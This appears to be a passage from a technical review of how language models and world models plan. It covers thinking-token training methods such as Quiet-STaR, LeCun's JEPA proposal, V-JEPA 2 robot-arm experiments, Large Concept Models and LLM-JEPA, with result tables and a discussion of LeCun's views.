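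Training the model to think at only some positions reduces the computation. With one position per document, a training step in RLP took 2.25 times as long as one of ordinary fine-tuning. But a random position is often a poor choice, since most words can be predicted without thinking. Picking hard tokens, as the Microsoft group did, makes better use of the computation but requires another model to find them.

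Shortening the thoughts is a less promising way to save compute. When Hatamizadeh and colleagues limited output to 64 tokens, the small model's average fell to 11.5%, about a third of its score before training. The average was 38.9% with a limit of 1,024 tokens and 42.2% with 2,048, and doubling the limit again barely raised it.

Quiet-STaR also needs extra computation when it is used, because the model writes a thought before every output token. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) trains a model in stages, from easier to harder ways of reasoning, and in the last stage uses reinforcement learning to return it to ordinary next-token prediction without written thoughts. Xu and colleagues removed written steps in a similar way on the star graphs. A model trained with RLP can instead reason once before answering, as other reasoning models do.

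### The next word and the distant goal

All three rewards depend on the words immediately after the thought. In Quiet-STaR, predicting more than one token ahead raised accuracy by 0.3 points on GSM8K and 3.1 points on CommonsenseQA. Predicting more than two tokens ahead brought no further gain in a test with 12-token thoughts, although the researchers believed the thoughts became more coherent.

Even a reward for one token can encourage planning if that token depends on a distant goal, as do the time for the gratin and the first step in a star graph. In a grant proposal, thinking about the work described on page nine could help predict the budget on page two. But after "The total budget is", the next token may be only a dollar sign, which the model can predict without thinking. Training rewards the useful thought only if it happens to select the position just before the figure.

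Rewarding a longer continuation would help with this. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) rewards a model for correctly predicting the next segment of a text instead of the next token, and reports that performance improves steadily with more training computation. A segment contains more information about where a text is going, but it is also harder to grade, because a correct prediction can be worded differently from the original.

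Even with a longer target, the model doesn't have to continue from its own earlier choices, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero did. In all three methods, the real text resumes after the rewarded prediction, so a poor guess about the gratin doesn't change what happens later in the passage.

The published thoughts also look more like forecasts than plans. In one Quiet-STaR example, the upcoming text explains how to make magnesium nitride. In its thought, the model retrieves the fact that the reaction starts from magnesium and nitrogen, which helps it predict that the next step is heating the metal. In another example, the thought describes something as tending to be "the more difficult" and the text continues with "trickiest for students", so the thought is little more than a rough version of the next few words.

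Thoughts from Reinforcement Pre-Training are longer and do weigh alternatives. After the words "go over some" in a text about vectors, the model considers "examples", "steps" and "methods", and looks at the document's headings for clues. Dong and colleagues report that such thoughts show 162% more signs of forming hypotheses than the original model's problem solving, though they measured this by counting phrases such as "probably" and "something like". The model is comparing guesses about what the author wrote, not what would happen after each choice, as a planner would.

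The two kinds of comparison coincide when the author planned and the earlier text gives the model enough information to reconstruct the plan, as in the gratin example. It is unclear how often this happens. Zelikman and colleagues suspect that extra thought makes little or no difference for most online text, and thoughts barely improved their model's prediction of the average token. Most of the improvement came on a minority of difficult tokens, such as the name of a theorem or the first words of the next step in a proof.

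## Planning with a learned world model

In the position paper *A path towards autonomous machine intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed an alternative to language models that predicts the effects of actions instead of an author's next words. The machine would learn how the world changes largely by watching it, then plan by searching for the actions whose predicted outcome minimizes a cost function. Researchers at Meta have since used part of this design to control a robot arm, and others have tried to adapt it to text.

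### LeCun's proposal

Let $s_1$ be the present state and $P$ the learned world model, so that $s_{t+1} = P(s_t, a_t)$. In its simplest form, planning then means finding

$$\arg\min_{a_1, \ldots, a_T} C(s_{T+1})$$

where the cost $C$ is low for good outcomes. For the cook, it might be the number of dishes that are cold or unfinished at seven. This is the textbook search problem with two changes: the machine has to learn the effects of actions, and a cost replaces the yes-or-no goal test.

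LeCun wanted every part of the system to be differentiable, which means the machine can calculate how a small change in an action would change the cost. It could then improve a plan by repeatedly adjusting the actions to lower the cost, instead of trying separate alternatives.

His world model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One encoder turns an observation $x$, such as the first part of a video, into a representation. Another does the same for $y$, the part that follows. A predictor then learns to get from the first representation to the second, by minimizing

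$$D\big(\text{Pred}(\text{Enc}(x)),\ \text{Enc}(y)\big)$$

where $D$ measures the distance between the two. The model never has to produce $y$ itself. A model that predicts pixels has to account for the position of every leaf on a tree, which nobody can foresee and which rarely matters. An encoder can leave such details out.

The argument is weaker for text. A sentence can also continue in many ways, but a language model can assign a probability to every possible next token, while no model can list every possible next frame of a video.

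JEPA can collapse, meaning that both encoders give the same constant output for every input. The prediction is then always perfect, but the model has learned nothing. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by making the second encoder a slowly moving average of the first. Training adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce the prediction error, while the second encoder changes only through the averaging. Collapse would still give an error of zero, so this method makes it unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

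For long plans, LeCun proposed stacking JEPAs in a hierarchy, with higher levels that predict further ahead in less detail. A cook can plan when to put a gratin in the oven without predicting how their hand will move toward the oven door. The higher level would plan the order of the dishes, and each step of that plan would become a goal for the level below.

### V-JEPA 2 and the robot arm

Assran and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They removed patches from each clip and trained the model to predict the representations of the missing patches. This requires no labels, but it doesn't teach the model about actions. At this stage, the model has learned how scenes usually continue.

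One test of this knowledge used videos of people cooking in 45 kitchens. The model had to predict an action, such as "wash sink", from a clip that ended a second before the action began. With a small added classifier, its top five guesses included the right action 39.7% of the time, averaged over kinds of action, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system. Accuracy fell when the model had to predict further ahead.

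To make the model useful for planning, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people had operated by remote control. The videos had no task descriptions, rewards or labels showing which attempts had succeeded. But each frame came with a record of the arm's position, orientation and grip, so the researchers could calculate each action by subtracting one frame's values from the next frame's. The predictor learned to use the frames so far and an action to predict the representation of the next frame, a quarter of a second later.

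The user gives the goal as a picture. If $z_k$ is the representation of the current camera image, $s_k$ the state of the arm and $z_g$ the representation of the goal picture, the cost of a series of actions is

$$\mathcal{E}(a_1, \ldots, a_T) = \| P(a_1, \ldots, a_T;\ s_k, z_k) - z_g \|_1$$

The system samples 800 candidates, finds those with the lowest cost, samples 800 more around them, and so on for ten rounds. It carries out the first action of the resulting plan, takes a new picture and plans again. Replanning makes up for some errors in the world model. In one task, the right move was 10 centimeters along one axis, but the predicted cost was lowest at about 5. If the arm stops short, the system plans the next move from there.

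The researchers tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in its training videos. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded robot movements. Each figure is an average across the two laboratories, with ten trials in each.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
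| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

V-JEPA 2 did at least as well on every task. Oddly, it succeeded more often at picking up and placing the box than at just grasping it, so the separate figures are probably only a rough guide.

Predicting representations also made planning much faster. The researchers used the same planning method with Cosmos, a video-generation model from Nvidia. On the same graphics processor, V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose an action, while Cosmos took four minutes to choose from a tenth as many candidates. V-JEPA 2 therefore evaluated about 150 times as many candidates per second. It also succeeded more often, placing the cup in 80% of trials and the box in 50%, while Cosmos never placed either.

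In this comparison, the planner looked only one action ahead, a movement of at most about 13 centimeters. V-JEPA 2's success rates are identical to those from the second laboratory in the main test, so at least half of the main results presumably came from one-step plans too. A one-step planner chooses the action whose immediate result looks best, without considering what comes later. This works for reaching because each move toward the goal also makes the camera image look more like the goal picture.

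Planning toward a picture of the final goal alone doesn't work for picking something up and placing it, because the hand may first have to move away from the destination to get the object. The researchers therefore supplied two more pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The system worked toward the first picture for four steps, the second for ten and the final goal for four. People thus chose the intermediate goals, which is the job of the higher level in LeCun's hierarchy.

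Assran and colleagues acknowledge that the task would require longer plans without these pictures. They say longer plans are difficult because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially. The system was also sensitive to the camera's position, and they tried several positions by hand before finding one that worked.

*The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) cites LeWorldModel, a 2026 JEPA that learns end to end from pixels. V-JEPA 2, by contrast, learned visual representations first and then learned to predict the effects of actions.

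### Predicting the next sentence's meaning

Meta had already tried predicting representations of text. In *Large Concept Models*, Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024) observe that a speaker who repeats a talk changes the words but keeps the order of the ideas. They treat each sentence as one idea. An existing encoder called SONAR turns each sentence into an embedding, and the Large Concept Model (LCM) predicts the next embedding. A decoder then turns the prediction into words, in any of 200 languages. The Leuven planner predicted only which of 1,024 kinds of sentence came next and left the content to a language model, whereas the LCM has to predict the content too.

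SONAR stays fixed, so collapse is not a risk here. But when Barrault and colleagues trained an LCM to minimize the distance to the true next embedding, it seemed to predict the average of the plausible ones. If an article could continue with Weeks either winning or losing an election, the point halfway between the two embeddings may not correspond to any sensible sentence. This LCM came closest to the true embeddings but wrote the least coherent stories, scoring 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. A version that used diffusion, the method in STAR-LDM, could predict a single continuation and scored 0.97.

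V-JEPA 2 also minimizes a distance, but it receives the arm's next action as input, which leaves much less uncertainty about the next quarter of a second. A model predicting the next sentence of an article has no comparable input.

An ordinary language model did slightly better than even the diffusion versions. The researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama-type model on the same data as the 1.6-billion-parameter LCMs. It scored 34.9 on overlap with reference stories, compared with 33.6 for the best LCM, and its stories were slightly more coherent.

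Meta also trained an LCM with 7 billion parameters. *Distillation of Meta's Large Concept Models Paper* reports its results for shortening long documents to a tenth of their length. The LCM scored 29.4 on the same overlap measure, about the same as Google's Gemma 7B at 29.3 but far below Llama 3.1 8B at 42.9. These models learned from different data, so the comparison is weak evidence about the method.

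In *SONAR-LLM*, Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues (2025) compared the methods more closely by training each on the same texts with similar network designs. GPT-4o rated the children's stories from the ordinary model best. The researchers then trained larger models, with about 1.3 billion parameters, to summarize news articles. The table shows how much the models' summaries overlapped with human ones.

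| Model | One-sentence summaries | Longer summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model | 18.9 | 18.7 |
| LCM, minimizing distance | 12.2 | 7.6 |
| LCM, diffusion | 12.0 | 10.2 |
| SONAR-LLM | 19.3 | 16.0 |

SONAR-LLM, the researchers' own hybrid, predicts a sentence embedding, as an LCM does, but its training error is calculated on the words the decoder produces from that embedding. It did much better than either LCM, so most of the LCMs' shortfall seems to come from how they were trained rather than from working a sentence at a time. The researchers ran each configuration only once and did little tuning.

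Larger units may still help with long texts. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) added a module that predicts concepts covering several tokens. The resulting model predicted text better than a baseline, and its advantage grew as the training texts lengthened from 512 to 2,048 tokens. A model can improve at predicting text without planning, however.

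### Adding a representation loss

Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025), in *LLM-JEPA*, kept next-token prediction and added a JEPA loss to it. Their method needs two versions of the same content, such as an English description of a search pattern and the code for that pattern. The full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{next token}} + \lambda\, d\big(\text{Pred}(\text{Enc}(\text{text})),\ \text{Enc}(\text{code})\big)$$

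where Enc is the language model's own internal state at the end of a passage, $d$ is a distance and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new part. The table compares the method with ordinary fine-tuning of the same models.

| Model and task | Ordinary | LLM-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, search patterns | 57.3% | 71.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 32.4% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, database queries | 47.5% | 50.6% |
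| Llama 3.2 3B, search patterns | 74.6% | 77.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B, search patterns | 87.3% | 87.8% |

The gains were large for some models and tiny for those that already did well. Huang and colleagues tried up to 20 settings of the new loss for each case and reported the best. They found no pattern in which settings worked, and some of the smaller gains may come from this search. Training with the method also takes three times as much computation.

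The new loss cannot replace next-token prediction, without which the model produced only empty output. The study did not test planning, and the new loss doesn't teach the model what happens next. An English description and its code mean the same thing, so getting from one to the other is closer to translation than to foresight.

Later work has addressed some of the method's practical limits. *DLLM-JEPA* applies the method to diffusion language models and makes both versions from a single text, so it needs no paired data. It reports a gain of 1.8 points on GSM8K. *ER-JEPA* (Pu, Fan and Lian, 2026) argues that bringing the two representations close together does not by itself make predictions accurate or stable, and adds a memory of earlier training pairs.

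### Actions and costs in text

Text mostly lacks two things that V-JEPA 2 had, and the first is a record of actions. The robot arm's sensors measured every movement, and the next frame showed its effect. A finished text contains the results of the writer's choices but rarely the choices themselves. If a novelist decided at the start that a friend would turn out to be a double agent, the first chapter doesn't record that decision.

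Researchers can use a substitute for the action, such as a token in next-latent prediction or a writing action in the Leuven planner. But both substitutes come from the text the author wrote, so they provide no information about what the author could have written instead.

Some texts record actions and their effects. An email thread may contain an offer and the client's reply, and a software project may contain a code change and the test results that followed. But each thread shows what happened after one offer, and a planner has to compare several. The robot data came closer to allowing this comparison, because the arm had moved in many different ways and the recordings included failures.

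People also choose their actions for reasons the text may leave out. Suppose a company offers discounts mainly to clients who have complained by phone and are about to leave. A model that has read only the emails could learn that discounts drive clients away. It would predict the next email well but give bad advice about what to write.

The other missing element is the cost function. A picture of a cup on a shelf can serve as a goal because it shows the result without the movements that produced it. The equivalent for a grant proposal would be the finished proposal, and a writer who had that would not need a planner. The goal has to be less specific, such as convincing the reviewers, but the text of a proposal doesn't record whether it convinced anyone.

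Distances between sentence embeddings can also be misleading. "Put a on b" and "put b on a" use the same words, so an encoder may place them close together, although only one builds the right tower. Barrault and colleagues describe the reverse problem in SONAR, where a small change to an embedding can destroy much of the sentence's meaning.

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems supplies both missing elements without a separate world model. The tokens a model writes are its actions, it makes many attempts at the same problem, and the checker provides the cost function. This helps explain why reasoning models have improved at planning so much faster than models that learn only from unlabeled text.

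### LeCun's current position

At a conference in July 2026, LeCun again argued that language models are a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports that he expects them to become more useful wherever generating code helps, but thinks this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". His company, AMI, has raised $1.03 billion to build systems that understand the physical world, reason and plan.

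The planning results, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro's on the hard PDDL tasks, are strong evidence against his narrower claim, made in the debate with Adam Brown, that language models cannot truly plan. GPT-6 Astra came closest to his proposal in the maze, where it wrote programs to model the patrols and find routes. This was planning with a learned world model, although the model was a program and not a JEPA.

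These results do not settle LeCun's broader claim. The puzzles and games have exact states and fixed rules, while he is mainly concerned with the physical world, where a planner has to work from noisy images and cannot write down everything that matters. But V-JEPA 2 does not yet show that his design can make long plans there, because it planned only one movement ahead and needed people to supply the intermediate goals. A fairer test would give both kinds of system the same physical task, such as laying a table, with only the final goal.

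The two approaches could also work together. Assran and colleagues suggest connecting their world model to a language model so that people can state goals in words. The language model might also supply the intermediate goals, such as "grip the cup", that the researchers provided as pictures.
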